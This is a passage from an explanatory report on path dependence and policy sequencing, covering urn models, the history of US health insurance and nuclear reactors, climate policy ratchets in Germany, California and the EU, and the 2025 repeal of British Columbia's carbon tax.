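The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of how early luck can have lasting effects. The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball drawn is maroon, the urn then holds two maroon balls and one brown, so the chance that the next is maroon rises from 50% to 67%.

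After two draws the urn holds maroon and brown balls in a ratio of 3 to 1, 2 to 2 or 1 to 3, each with a one-in-three chance. After three draws four mixtures are possible, each with a one-in-four chance. The pattern continues, so the long-run share of maroon balls could be anything from almost none to almost all, and no share is more likely than another. But whatever share emerges will last, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. When 60 of 100 balls are maroon, adding another maroon ball raises the share only to 60.4%.

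In 1983, Arthur, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski studied a more general urn, in which the chance of adding a colour depends on its share but need not equal it. Two other groups found the same model independently, according to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025). For example, the chances could be proportional to the squares of the numbers of balls. With two maroon balls and one brown, the odds on maroon would then be 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The table shows a run of maroon draws under both rules.

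| Maroon and brown balls in the urn | Chance of maroon, Pólya urn | Chance of maroon, squares rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 80% |
| 3 and 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 4 and 1 | 80% | 94% |

Under the squares rule, one colour's share always ends up approaching 100%, and luck in the early draws largely decides which colour it is.

Arthur reached a similar result by modelling how people choose between two technologies, A and B. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose each buyer's favourite starts out worth 2 points more to her than the alternative, and each earlier adopter adds half a point to a technology's value. At first everyone picks her favourite, so the lead moves back and forth at random. Once one technology is five adopters ahead, its lead is worth 2.5 points,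 so even buyers who prefer the other one choose it and the lead can only grow. A technology gets five adopters ahead after 25 buyers on average.

A government could try to rescue the losing technology with a subsidy. To win over a buyer who naturally prefers that technology, the subsidy has to be worth more than 3 points when the leader is 10 adopters ahead, and more than 48 when it is 100 ahead. Acting early is far cheaper, but the government then has to choose before it knows much about either technology. Levin and colleagues mention California's early subsidies for wind power, which helped produce cheap turbines that worked badly and reinforced the belief that alternative energy was unreliable.

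### Why growing benefits are not enough

It would be wrong to conclude from these models that every policy with growing benefits will lock itself in. In *Path Dependence* (2006), Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, proved that increasing returns are neither sufficient nor necessary for early events to change the long-run result.

He used an urn with one maroon ball and two brown ones to show that increasing returns are not sufficient. Drawing a maroon ball adds one ball of each colour, which raises maroon's share from 33% to 40% on the first draw. Drawing a brown ball adds two brown balls on the first draw, four on the second, six on the third and so on. Drawing either colour makes it more likely to be drawn again, so both have increasing returns. But brown's returns grow so much faster that it always ends up filling almost the whole urn, and luck affects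 only how soon this happens.

Page thinks the history of the car was similar. Petrol, steam and electric cars all benefited from growing sales about a century ago, and electric cars outsold petrol ones at first. But most Americans lived in the countryside, where petrol was much easier to deliver than electricity. He suggests that the petrol engine would probably win almost every time if history were rerun.

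His other example is an urn with balls of four colours. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, and green and brown work the same way. No single colour has increasing returns, because drawing a colour makes it less likely to be drawn next time. But each pair does, because drawing either of its colours makes the pair more likely to be drawn next time. Painting the red balls maroon and the green balls brown would produce an ordinary Pólya urn, in which chance in the early draws fixes each colour's lasting share.

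According to Page, it matters more whether one choice gets in the way of another. Suppose a salesman goes door to door offering QWERTY typewriters and a rival type. If people are willing to own both, and buying one doesn't make the other less useful, both eventually sell to everyone who would want them, whichever sold first. The order of early sales has a lasting effect when each sale of one type lowers the value of the other, or when people have the money or space for only one. Growing benefits then amplify this effect but do not create it.

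This exposes a gap in Levin and colleagues' method. They cite Page's article for several of their definitions, but their three questions are all about support for the policy, not about what it displaces. The schools they propose for solar installers could thrive and produce loyal graduates while coal plants also multiplied. Emissions would keep rising unless solar power also took customers, investment or land away from coal.

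An analyst should also compare how fast the benefits of a policy and its rival are growing. Under a rule that a person must review every claim an insurer's AI rejects, reviewers may get better at the work each year, and claimants may value the reviews more. But if automated decisions become cheaper and more accurate at a much faster rate, the rule could still lose out, like the maroon balls in Page's lopsided urn.

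The four-colour urn is more encouraging for policy designers, because two policies can sustain each other when neither would last alone. A building code that required solar panels would create jobs for graduates of an installers' school, and a supply of trained installers would make the code easier to obey. Levin and colleagues favour combining policies for similar reasons.

Page also points out that the order of draws makes no difference in a Pólya urn. Three maroon draws followed by a brown one leave the urn with the same contents as a brown draw followed by three maroon ones. Order matters only if the effect of a choice changes with time, for example because other institutions develop around an old law. A government deciding which of two policies to adopt first therefore needs evidence that the effect of adopting them changes with time, not just that each policy becomes more popular.

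### Two American histories

Levin and colleagues trace the four processes through two cases. Americans came to get health insurance through their employers, and light water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel, came to dominate nuclear power.

| Process | Health insurance | Light water reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate stickiness | Ending a tax exemption would have taken a popular benefit from members | Contractors made money from the choice at once |
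| Rising costs of reversal | Employers, hospitals and doctors learned to run a complicated private system | The US Navy trained its people on light water |
| Rising benefits | Insurers could hire staff whom colleges had already trained | The navy favoured light water companies in its contracts |
| Positive feedback | Newly insured workers joined those who already supported private cover | Civilian buyers chose the most advanced design, which strengthened its lead |

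The insurance system began with a small local arrangement in 1929, when a group of teachers in Dallas got Baylor University Hospital to provide 21 days of care for a fixed payment of $6, according to Thomasson, in *Health Insurance in the United States*. Other hospitals copied the idea during the Depression, when private hospitals were filling only 62% of their beds and needed a steady income. Their plans eventually combined under the name Blue Cross. In 1934 states began to pass special laws that exempted the plans from tax and from the reserves that ordinary insurers had to hold, on the grounds that the plans often helped people with low incomes.

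Levin and colleagues treat the tax exemption as the trigger. Blue Cross had 600,000 members in 1937, about 6 million in 1940 and over 15 million in 1945. The 1945 figure is low, if anything, since Burke puts it at almost 19 million in *Blue Cross subscribers, subscription income, and benefit expenditures*.

Commercial insurers had stayed out of the market because they expected sick people to be the keenest buyers. Blue Cross showed them how to avoid this problem by insuring whole groups of workers, most of whom were fairly young and healthy. Commercial insurers then overtook Blue Cross. Thomasson explains that its non-profit status required it to charge sick and healthy groups the same premium, while its competitors could offer healthy groups a lower one. By 1951 commercial hospital plans covered 41.5 million people, against 40.9 million in Blue Cross and Blue Shield, its counterpart for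 doctors' bills. Private insurance had spread as Levin and colleagues' theory describes, but the organisations that first received the tax exemption no longer led the market.

Nor did the system grow entirely by its own momentum. The federal government pushed it along several times:

- In 1942 Congress limited wage rises but let employers offer insurance, so firms that were short of workers competed with health benefits.
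- In 1943 tax officials ruled that some employer payments for group insurance did not count as workers' income.
- In 1945 the War Labor Board barred employers from cancelling or changing group insurance during a contract.
- In 1949 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that unions could bargain over insurance as part of wages.
- In 1954 Congress wrote a broader version of the 1943 exemption into the tax code.

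Thomasson thinks the tax treatment of employers' contributions was perhaps the most influential of these government policies. In a separate study of data from 1953 and 1958, *The Importance of Group Coverage*, she found that the tax subsidy increased the growth of group insurance and "cemented" the link with employment. Blue Cross had already grown tenfold between 1937 and 1940, before any of this, so its early growth didn't depend on these policies. But this small policy later received a lot of help, some of it because of a world war, and another might not grow as much if left alone.

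Page interprets the same history as a case of some choices limiting others. Wage controls kept firms from attracting workers by raising wages, and a medical system that catered to firms made it harder for individuals to buy their own health insurance.

Many people regret the result. Supporters of universal health care blame it for leaving the United States as the only industrialised country that does not provide care for all its citizens. Among critics who prefer free markets, Goodman argues in *Health Insurance* that Blue Cross and Blue Shield used advantages from state governments to gain a monopolistic position and ended a period of healthy competition. Two groups with opposite aims can both dislike a system and still fail to replace it, partly because neither wants the other's alternative.

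The political scientist Carolyn Tuohy described the development of such systems as an "accidental logic", and most of the people involved were trying to solve other problems. Hospitals wanted to fill beds, and wartime officials wanted to control inflation. Doctors were a partial exception. The American Medical Association adopted principles for prepaid plans in 1934, partly to answer supporters of compulsory public insurance, and Thomasson describes how doctors built their own plans to prevent it. In 1949 the association charged each member $25 to lobby against a national insurance bill, and the bill failed.

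The doctors' campaign is the closest either history comes to deliberate path dependence. It suggests that Levin and colleagues' strategy can work, but it worked for a wealthy, well-organised profession defending its own income. People trying to preserve human influence would be much more scattered, and they would have to restrain an industry richer than themselves.

### How the navy's choice shaped civilian power

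When governments first developed civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, and heavy water reactors were another serious option. But the US Navy had already put a great deal of work into light water reactors, and by the time civilian buyers appeared, light water was well ahead of its competitors. Levin and colleagues report that it made up more than 80% of installed American nuclear capacity by the mid-1980s.

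The navy chose its reactors deliberately, but without intending to decide how cities would get their electricity. Its purchases influenced the later market without the need for a law. For this reason, Levin and colleagues see public purchasing as a promising way to start a path, and they note that it also favoured gas turbines over steam turbines for aircraft engines.

The economist Robin Cowan (1990) used the case in *Nuclear Power Reactors* to argue that a possibly inferior technology can take over a market. He wrote that people consider light water reactors inferior to other designs. As with QWERTY, that claim is hard to test, because the rival designs never received the same investment and nobody knows how good they would have become. The case is stronger evidence that a large early customer can give a technology a lasting lead than that light water was the wrong choice.

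### When support fails to spread

Blue Cross and light water reactors both spread far beyond their first users, but many policies don't, even when the people they first cover like them. Levin and colleagues warn of three ways a policy can fail to spread, each involving a conflict between its first supporters and newcomers.

People who already benefit from a policy may block its extension to others because they expect to share a limited resource. Levin and colleagues suggest that some older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, may have resisted universal health care for fear that it would reduce their own benefits. Extending the rule on rejected insurance claims to bank loans could meet the same resistance, because people with insurance claims would wait longer if the number of public reviewers stayed fixed. Funding that rose with the number of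 cases would remove most of their reason to object.

Some benefits exist only while few people have them. An insurer that voluntarily promised human review might charge more because customers could not get that promise elsewhere. It would sincerely support human review as a product, but it would lose its advantage if a law required every insurer to offer it. A government might even mistake the insurer's success for a sign that the industry was ready for such a law. Levin and colleagues call this a niche market.

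A policy can also gain new supporters by giving up what its existing supporters valued, in which case support moves from one group to another without growing. Levin and colleagues compare this to the arcade game "whack-a-mole", in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. For example, a regulator might persuade insurers to accept the review rule by exempting small claims, but lose the support of the claimants who had campaigned for it.

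Technical standards can create the same conflict. Levin and colleagues found that the tower of one wind turbine model differed in weight by 30 tons depending on whether it met the international standard or a separate German one. A common standard would make it easier to sell turbines across borders and attract more companies to the industry. But different standards let engineers learn which designs work best, and local companies that had supported wind power under their own country's rules might lose business to foreign competitors. A policy designer who wants the support of both groups has to find out in advance how much each would lose and whether the gains from a larger market would make up for it.

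## Policy sequencing and ratchets in climate policy

A policy can win supporters, spread and last for decades without becoming strict enough to solve its problem. Climate researchers have therefore studied policy sequencing, which means choosing early policies to remove obstacles to stricter later ones. The intended later policy is usually a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for each tonne of greenhouse gas through a tax or tradable permits. Most economists consider it the cheapest way to cut emissions, but few governments have managed to introduce a high one.

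### Four barriers to a strict policy

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) set out a model of sequencing in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, and published it as a journal article, *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), the following year. They describe four barriers that limit how strict a climate policy can be:

- Cost: each further cut in emissions tends to be more expensive than the last, especially while clean technology is new.
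- Distribution of gains and losses: the firms that would pay are few and well organised, while the people who would benefit are scattered.
- Institutions: an agency may lack expertise, or a ministry or parliament may be able to veto the policy.
- Free riding: other countries benefit from the cuts without paying for them, and factories may move there.

Suppose each of the four barriers caps the carbon price at a certain level, in dollars per tonne. The lowest of these caps then limits the price.

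| Stage | Cost | Distribution | Institutions | Free riding | Highest possible price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 25 | 35 | 50 | 25 |
| Subsidies build an industry that supports the policy | 40 | 45 | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| The government also trains a capable regulator | 40 | 45 | 55 | 50 | 40 |

Polluters would defeat any carbon price above $25 at first, so training the regulator before paying the subsidies would not have raised the price. Once the new industry has more political influence than the polluters, weak institutions become the main limit on how high the price can go.

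A policy that weakens one barrier can strengthen another. If the subsidies raised electricity bills enough to lower the cost barrier's limit on the price from $40 to $30, the second-stage price could reach only $30 instead of $35. Pahle and colleagues define success as progress against at least one barrier without setbacks on the others, and they acknowledge that setbacks are hard to detect. Nobody can measure these barriers in dollars, and in practice they overlap. The model can help a government consider which barrier to tackle first, but it can't determine what price to set.

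Pahle and colleagues distinguish tightening a policy ("ratcheting up") from widening it to new industries or places ("ratcheting out"). For example, a price of $25 on power stations that produce 40% of a country's emissions averages $10 across all its emissions. Raising the price to $35 brings the average to $14, while keeping it at $25 but covering 80% of emissions brings the average to $20. Widening raises the average more in this case, but it also gives the newly covered companies a reason to object.

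In this report, a ratchet makes a policy easier to tighten than to loosen. Neither "sequencing" nor "ratchet" implies that the change will last, and in the model a later government can still cut the price.

### How Germany and California built up their policies

Germany started with a feed-in tariff, which guarantees producers of renewable power a fixed price for years. A law passed in 2000 also guaranteed them a grid connection and a buyer for their electricity. Solar power then needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. The government expected manufacturers' costs to fall as they gained experience, and the tariff gave them a protected market in which to do so. Costs did fall steeply, although by the mid-2010s the world market was driving most of the decline.

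The tariff also created supporters. The big utilities were reluctant to change, so lawmakers designed the payments to benefit newcomers, including equipment manufacturers and outside investors, who went on to defend the law. In 2002 the environment minister took over responsibility for renewable energy from the economics ministry, which had mostly served established industries. Germany later raised its 2020 target for the share of electricity from renewables from 20% to 30% and added a target of at least 80% by 2050. The European Union's carbon market, which Germany helped to develop, opened in 2005.

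The tariff's success caused problems because there was no limit on how many projects could claim it. Solar panels spread so quickly that the surcharge on electricity rose from €35.90 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.70 in 2013. After much public criticism, the government made the payments depend more on market prices and later set them by auction. By 2016 it had also exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's power, from some or all of the surcharge.

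California's sequence began with air pollution control in the 1960s, when the state created its Air Resources Board. Decades of this work gave the board the expertise and trust it later needed to run a carbon market, according to PIK's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*. In 2002 California required utilities to buy a share of their power from renewable sources and passed a law to limit emissions from new cars. A 2006 law limited the state's total emissions and led to a carbon market covering most of the economy. Lawmakers extended the market in 2025.

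From 2007–09 to 2015, the price of installing large solar plants in the US fell by almost 60%, which helped California raise its target for renewable power from 20% to 33% and then 50%. In 2010, opponents proposed a ballot measure that would have effectively repealed the state's climate rules. Renewable energy companies, which had grown under earlier policies, helped defeat it.

California also made some policies harder to reverse after trying them out. Its agencies introduced several measures as regulations, which a later administration could have withdrawn on its own, and the legislature then made them law. A policy can therefore gain some of its durability after officials know that it works.

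Pahle and colleagues set a demanding test for claims that one policy prepared the way for another. An analyst has to show that a barrier existed, that the early policy helped remove it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. California's carbon market only partly meets this test. State advisers recommended it as a cheap way to cover many industries, not as a response to a crisis like Germany's, so Pahle and colleagues see it more as a widening of climate policy than a tightening. They also chose Germany and California because both were leaders, so their evidence, like that of Levin and colleagues, is skewed towards policies that survived.

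### Industrial policy that creates its own supporters

The political side of the model comes largely from Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey, Eric Biber and John Zysman, who published *Winning coalitions for climate policy* in 2015. Grist's *Want a global carbon price?* quotes their contrast between "the powerful few" who pay for carbon regulation and "the weak many" who benefit from it.

Industrial policy can reverse this pattern. A subsidy for wind farms gives a lot of money to a few companies and costs each taxpayer very little. The companies then have a reason to lobby for more climate policy, including a carbon price that would burden their competitors. Meckling and his co-authors sum this up as "carrots buy sticks". They recommend aiming the early benefits at particular industries, according to *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015), a summary from their university.

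Of the 54 countries, states and provinces that had some form of carbon pricing by 2013, about two-thirds had earlier adopted a feed-in tariff or a requirement to buy renewable power, E&E News reported. This supports the case for policy sequencing only if such policies were less common in places without a carbon price.

Subsidies also become harder to afford as they succeed. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* gives the example of electric cars, which are expensive at first, so taxpayers in general end up helping richer people buy them. A government can accept this while sales are small, but the expense and the unfairness both grow with the market. The government therefore has to move to another policy before voters turn against the subsidy.

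### The order of policies in large emitters

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) made the missing comparison in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, using a database of national climate policies in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They sorted the policies into eight types, including regulations, subsidies, research funding and carbon pricing, and then into five sectors, such as transport and buildings, plus a sixth category for general policies. A country that had used all eight types in all six categories would score 48.

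Fifteen of the countries had adopted a national carbon price by the end of 2020. In 12 of them, carbon pricing usually came after all seven other policy types. The 15 countries averaged a score of 29.5 when they adopted carbon pricing, while countries that still had no carbon price in 2020 had averaged 19.7 in 2015, the average year of adoption. Countries with higher scores also tended to start with higher carbon prices, although this result was less robust. In the published version, *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (2022), Linsenmeier and colleagues call such sequences "a consistent pattern in the data".

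Linsenmeier and colleagues do not claim that the early policies necessarily caused the later ones. A country with capable officials and little gas of its own might adopt both many climate policies and a carbon price for the same underlying reasons. When they controlled for more national characteristics, the link between a country's score and its adoption of carbon pricing weakened. A planned carbon price could also be the reason for earlier policies, because a government may subsidise clean technology first to make the price easier to bear.

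The sample and the scoring method raise further doubts. Five of the 15 countries, including Germany and France, got their carbon price through the same EU decision in 2003, so they are closer to one case than to five. The sample omits Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland because the database was incomplete. These countries were among the first to price carbon and may have adopted policies in a different order. The score counts types of policy without measuring their strength, so an information leaflet can count as much as a ban.

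Chaianong, Lilliestam and Milioritsas propose a more direct test in *Which drives what?*, using 20 years of data to see whether strict policies come before or after emissions cuts. Even this test would show only which tends to come first, not whether one causes the other.

The timing is less encouraging for applying the same approach to AI. On average, countries adopted their carbon price between 5 and 18 years after their other climate policies. More recent adopters needed fewer earlier policies, perhaps because clean technology had become cheaper and they could copy other countries, which the first countries to regulate a new technology cannot do.

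### Rival supporters in the European Union

In *Starting low, reaching high?*, Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020) traced the history of the EU's carbon market and its renewable energy law through documents and interviews with 19 experts, most of them German.

The EU's carbon market began very weakly. Each government set its own limit on emissions and gave away almost all the permits, favouring its own industries so much that there were too many permits and the price was low. The weak start helped governments strengthen the market later. The low price contradicted alarming forecasts of what the market would cost and showed that it needed reform. Governments had also found it so unpleasant to bargain with their own companies that they were glad to hand the job to the EU. From 2013 a single limit covered all of them and fell by 1.74% a year, and a 2018 reform raised the annual reduction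 to 2.2% from 2021. The free permits helped too, because companies lobbied for a larger share of them instead of trying to abolish the market.

Support for renewables was less stable. Several countries kept paying generous rates after solar panels had become much cheaper, so investors made large profits at electricity customers' expense. Spain, the Czech Republic, Italy and Bulgaria then cut or suspended their schemes so abruptly that many people in the industry lost their jobs.

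The renewables industry also did not become the ally that Meckling and colleagues had predicted. It did not support the carbon market at first, partly because it feared losing its subsidies, and seven of the interviewees described a strong rivalry between supporters of the two policies. Renewable energy eventually made stricter carbon pricing easier, but Leipprand and colleagues attribute this more to falling technology costs and lessons from earlier mistakes than to an alliance. The industry came to favour high carbon prices only later.

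Leipprand and colleagues chose the EU as a place where sequencing was especially likely to work, so the long absence of an alliance there is stronger evidence against the "carrots buy sticks" theory than it would have been elsewhere.

### The Paris Agreement's five-year ratchet

The Paris Agreement of 2015 tries to tighten climate policy across the whole world. It has a repeating cycle:

1. Each country pledges a target for its own emissions and decides for itself how ambitious to be.
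2. It adopts policies to meet the target.
3. Every five years, governments review their collective progress.
4. Each country then submits a new pledge, which should go further than its last one.

The agreement does not penalise a country for missing its target. It relies on pressure from other governments and from the country's own citizens.

Pledges can become stricter on paper while policies stay the same. NewClimate Institute examined 25 countries and found that 18 were on course to meet their original pledges and 11 to meet their updated ones. The updated pledges of those 11 allowed more emissions than their existing policies would produce, so they could meet them without new policies. Other countries had raised their targets before adopting enough policies to meet the old ones. Oil and gas producers were among the most likely to tighten their pledges only on paper or not at all. In the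 barrier model, a pledge alone does little to weaken the opposition or build up a regulator.

The latest round of pledges, with targets for 2035, went badly. About two-thirds of countries submitted new pledges, according to the UN Environment Programme's text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Keeping all of them would cut global emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) explains that a 45% fall would be needed even for warming to peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates that the 2030 and 2035 targets together would lead to 2.6°C of warming by 2100, the same as before the round closed. It describes the United States, Canada and New Zealand as rolling back their climate policies.

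At the UN climate talks in November 2026, governments failed to agree on a proposed pact, partly because it had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). They also postponed a decision on guidance for future pledges.

The last ten years brought some progress. Emissions growth slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year after that, and solar and wind power spread faster than even optimistic forecasters had expected. It is hard to say how much of this the five-year cycle caused, since solar panel prices were already falling when governments signed the agreement.

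The EU's carbon market works more like a ratchet than the Paris cycle does. Its emissions limit falls every year by law, so politicians would have to act to stop it, whereas they have to act for a Paris pledge to have any effect. Thatcher's and Reagan's pension cuts, which were set to take effect later, worked like the carbon market's limit.

### How border carbon charges deal with free riding

A country with a high carbon price risks losing factories to countries without one. A border carbon charge reduces this risk by making importers pay for the emissions from producing their goods.

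Suppose producing a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the importing country has a carbon price of $60 a tonne. Its own steelmakers pay $120 for each tonne of steel, so it charges importers $120 as well. If the exporting country introduces a carbon price of $40, its steelmakers pay $80 at home and the border charge falls to $40. With a price of $60, the exporting country would collect the full $120 and the border charge would disappear. Its government has a reason to adopt a carbon price because it can keep money that would otherwise go abroad.

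This method can work without a world authority if the importing country's market is large enough that exporters don't want to lose it. It makes free-riding less of an obstacle for that country and encourages other countries to adopt the same policy.

However, the charge does not affect steel that the exporting country uses at home or sells elsewhere. A foreign company with both clean and dirty mills can send its cleanest steel to the country with the charge and sell the rest in other markets, without reducing its emissions. Officials also have to find out how much a factory on another continent emits.

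At the November 2026 climate talks, many developing countries criticised the EU's carbon charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, as a trade measure imposed without their agreement, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026) in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. Pahle and colleagues mention gentler ways to bring other countries in, such as paying reluctant ones to join. California took another approach and linked its carbon market to Quebec's. Germany's early spending on solar power made panels cheaper for everyone, so in that case free riders helped the policy to spread.

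### How a weak first step can lock in weakness

Pahle and colleagues accept that a flawed early policy may block a better one, and Pahle said that successful sequences are "by no means an automatism". In the worked example, subsidies raised the highest possible carbon price from $25 to $35. But the firms that received them might oppose any price above $30, because a higher price would give the government an excuse to end the subsidies. The country would then be stuck at $30, better off than at the start but unable to use the stronger institutions it later built.

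There are signs that early climate measures can obstruct stricter ones later. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewables lobby opposed a move to stricter carbon pricing that would replace the support it received. Governments often exempt old power plants from new pollution standards to get the standards passed, and then find the exemptions hard to withdraw. In North America, natural gas reduced emissions by displacing coal, but the companies that invested in it may resist deeper cuts that would put gas plants out of business. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner give a similar warning in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* and add that firms may collect far more public money than they need.

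A government can reduce the risk that a weak subsidy becomes hard to replace by giving it an end date or by gradually exposing the subsidized firms to market prices. But an end date also gives companies less reason to invest, so the subsidy creates fewer committed supporters. Features that make a weak policy easier to replace tend to make it less useful as a first step toward a stronger one.

The EU withdrew one early concession by making most power companies buy permits they had previously received free, but these companies could pass much of the cost on to their customers. Manufacturers that compete with foreign firms could not do this as easily, and many kept their free permits through the 2018 reform. Pahle and colleagues left it to later research to establish when the supporters who win one stage obstruct the next.

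## What happened to climate policies built to last

Most of the policies in the research on path dependence and sequencing had already lasted when they were studied. But in 2012 Levin and colleagues also named two examples that were still new, British Columbia's carbon tax and California's carbon market. British Columbia stopped taxing consumers' emissions on 1 April 2025. That September, California extended its market until the end of 2045.

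Two cases cannot show how often such policies last, and these two differ in much more than their design. But Levin and colleagues chose them before anyone knew how they would turn out, and explained what they thought would protect the Canadian tax, so we can check whether those protections were still in place when politicians turned against the tax.

### The supporters British Columbia was supposed to have

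British Columbia introduced its carbon tax in July 2008 at 10 Canadian dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide and raised it every year until it reached $30 in 2012. The tax added 2.3 cents to the price of a litre of petrol at first and 7.2 cents by 2012, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *A eulogy for carbon pricing and what comes next*. It was revenue neutral, so the government had to give back what it collected, which it did by cutting personal and corporate income taxes and paying a credit to poorer households.

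Levin and colleagues thought this design would entrench the tax because businesses gained from the tax cuts. They also expected support from municipalities and school boards that had promised to become carbon neutral, because these would lose their share of the revenue if the tax ended. But they thought the tax was still vulnerable because the government had not made its link to the income tax cuts obvious enough, and because policies are easier to reverse in parliamentary systems like Canada's than in the United States.

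The tax survived its first electoral challenge in 2009, when the opposition New Democratic Party (NDP) campaigned to "Axe the Tax" and lost. But over the following years, most of the benefits became separated from the tax.

Businesses were the first to lose their tax cut. In September 2017, British Columbia's new NDP government, which now wanted a higher carbon tax, abolished the legal requirement that the tax be revenue-neutral so that it could spend the money on cutting emissions, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Changing Tack*. The same budget update raised the general corporate tax rate from 11% back to 12%, its level before the carbon tax, according to *The NDP's carbon tax increase puts B.C. on a very different path* in Maclean's.

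Municipalities lost their share in 2021, when the province cancelled the programme without consulting them. The programme had helped pay for 2,723 local projects in 2018, from cycle lanes to composting, according to *Axed Climate Action Fund Worries Municipalities* (The Tyee, 2021). The municipalities' association passed a resolution demanding at least as much money from a new programme (UBCM, *CARIP Replacement Funding*, 2021), and the province replied that it was working on one.

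Even before then, the programme gave municipalities little reason to defend the tax. It paid them only about $8.4 million a year, according to the Delta Optimist's *Climate action program cancellation has Delta concerned*, and this money was a refund of carbon tax they had already paid. If the tax ended, they would lose the refund but would also stop paying the tax.

Individual taxpayers had no reason to worry either, because the government left the earlier income tax cuts in place when it abolished the carbon tax (MacLeod, 2025, *BC Kills ‘Toxic’ Consumer Carbon Tax in One Day*). The main benefit that still depended on the tax was the credit for poorer households, worth $504 a year to a person with an income under $41,000. The B.C. government estimated that an average family would have paid about $410 in carbon tax in 2025–26, so many people who received the full credit probably lost money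 when both ended. But they were not organised, and Logg-Scarvell (2025), in *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada*, found that no grassroots movement emerged anywhere in Canada to defend carbon pricing.

The diagnostic question about entrenchment should therefore also cover whether a policy's benefits would end with it, because people have a reason to defend the policy only if they would lose those benefits. The rule requiring human review of rejected insurance claims would meet this condition, since claimants would lose their right to a review as soon as the rule ended.

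### How a federal requirement propped up the tax

From 2019 the Canadian government required every province to have a carbon price of at least $20 a tonne, and imposed its own charge where a province fell short. British Columbia's tax had influenced the federal scheme, so this was the kind of expansion Levin and colleagues hoped for. The federal requirement also made British Columbia's tax harder to reverse, because if the province had abolished it, the federal charge would have replaced it.

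The federal minimum had risen to $80 by April 2024 and was due to reach $95 a year later. By then British Columbia's tax added about 17 cents to a litre of petrol, or $8.50 to a 50-litre tank. Inflation had made the cost of living a major political issue, and conservative politicians across Canada were campaigning to end the tax. In September 2024, shortly before a provincial election, the NDP premier, David Eby, promised to abolish British Columbia's tax if the federal government dropped its requirement.

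Mark Carney moved to end Canada's federal consumer carbon tax on 14 March 2025, soon after becoming prime minister. British Columbia's legislature began work on repealing the province's own tax on 31 March, the first day it met after that, and the bill became law before 2 a.m. the next day. The Greens had opposed it at earlier stages, but MacLeod reports that nobody voted against it at the final reading. A B.C. government statement quotes Eby as saying there was "no longer support for the measure". He also argued that the province could not compete if it were the only one with a substantial carbon tax.

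The tax had lasted almost 17 years, but it ended in less than 24 hours. Its survival since 2019 had been poor evidence of its popularity, because under a federal requirement the province could not have freed its residents from a carbon price. That requirement protected the tax for six years, but it also pushed the price far above the $30 at which the province had once stopped raising it, and made the tax depend on a federal decision.

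### Why California kept its market

California's carbon market covers large polluters and fuel suppliers. The state gives some permits away and auctions the rest. Levin and colleagues praised the market's regulator for publishing a plan to deal with unexpected side effects, which answered several groups' concerns before the market opened.

| | British Columbia's carbon tax | California's carbon market |
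|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the cost | A published tax on each litre of fuel, which rose on 1 April | Companies buy permits and can pass the cost on in their prices |
| Who received the money | At first taxpayers, companies and poorer households, later increasingly the government's own programmes | Transport, housing, wildfire prevention and other programmes, plus credits on household energy bills |
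| Role of the national government | Required a carbon price from 2019 to 2025 | President Trump ordered officials to stop enforcement of state climate policies in April 2025 |
| What happened if lawmakers did nothing | The tax continued | The market's legal authority ran out after 2030 |
| Outcome in 2025 | Repealed for consumers | Extended by 15 years |

British Columbia's politicians ended a policy that would have continued if they had done nothing, while California's renewed one that would have expired. Inertia therefore cannot explain why only California's policy survived, and its market must have had stronger support among those in power.

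Some of that support came from the money the market raised. Its auctions had paid for about $33 billion of climate investments since the market began, according to C2ES's *Durable Climate Policy in Uncertain Times*. Doubts about the market's future, along with regulatory delays, weakened the auctions in 2025 and cost the state an estimated $3 billion in revenue. The people who relied on this money therefore saw well before 2030 what losing the market would mean.

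A simpler explanation is that Democrats controlled the legislature. The extension passed without any Republican support, and a Republican majority might have let the market expire, however much money it raised. Washington State provides better evidence that voters can accept such a market, because voters there rejected a proposal in 2024 to repeal a similar one. New York, however, paused its plans for a market because of concerns about the cost.

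California also made concessions. The new law requires the regulator to consider changing the maximum permit price to protect consumers, and moves the credits on electricity bills to the months when bills are highest. Companies may use offsets (credits for emissions cuts made elsewhere) to meet 6% of their obligations, up from 4%. But ICAP's *California extends cap-and-trade to 2045, renames program “Cap-and-Invest”* reports that the state will now withdraw one permit for every offset used, which makes that part of the scheme stricter.

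### Charges on industry outlasted charges on drivers

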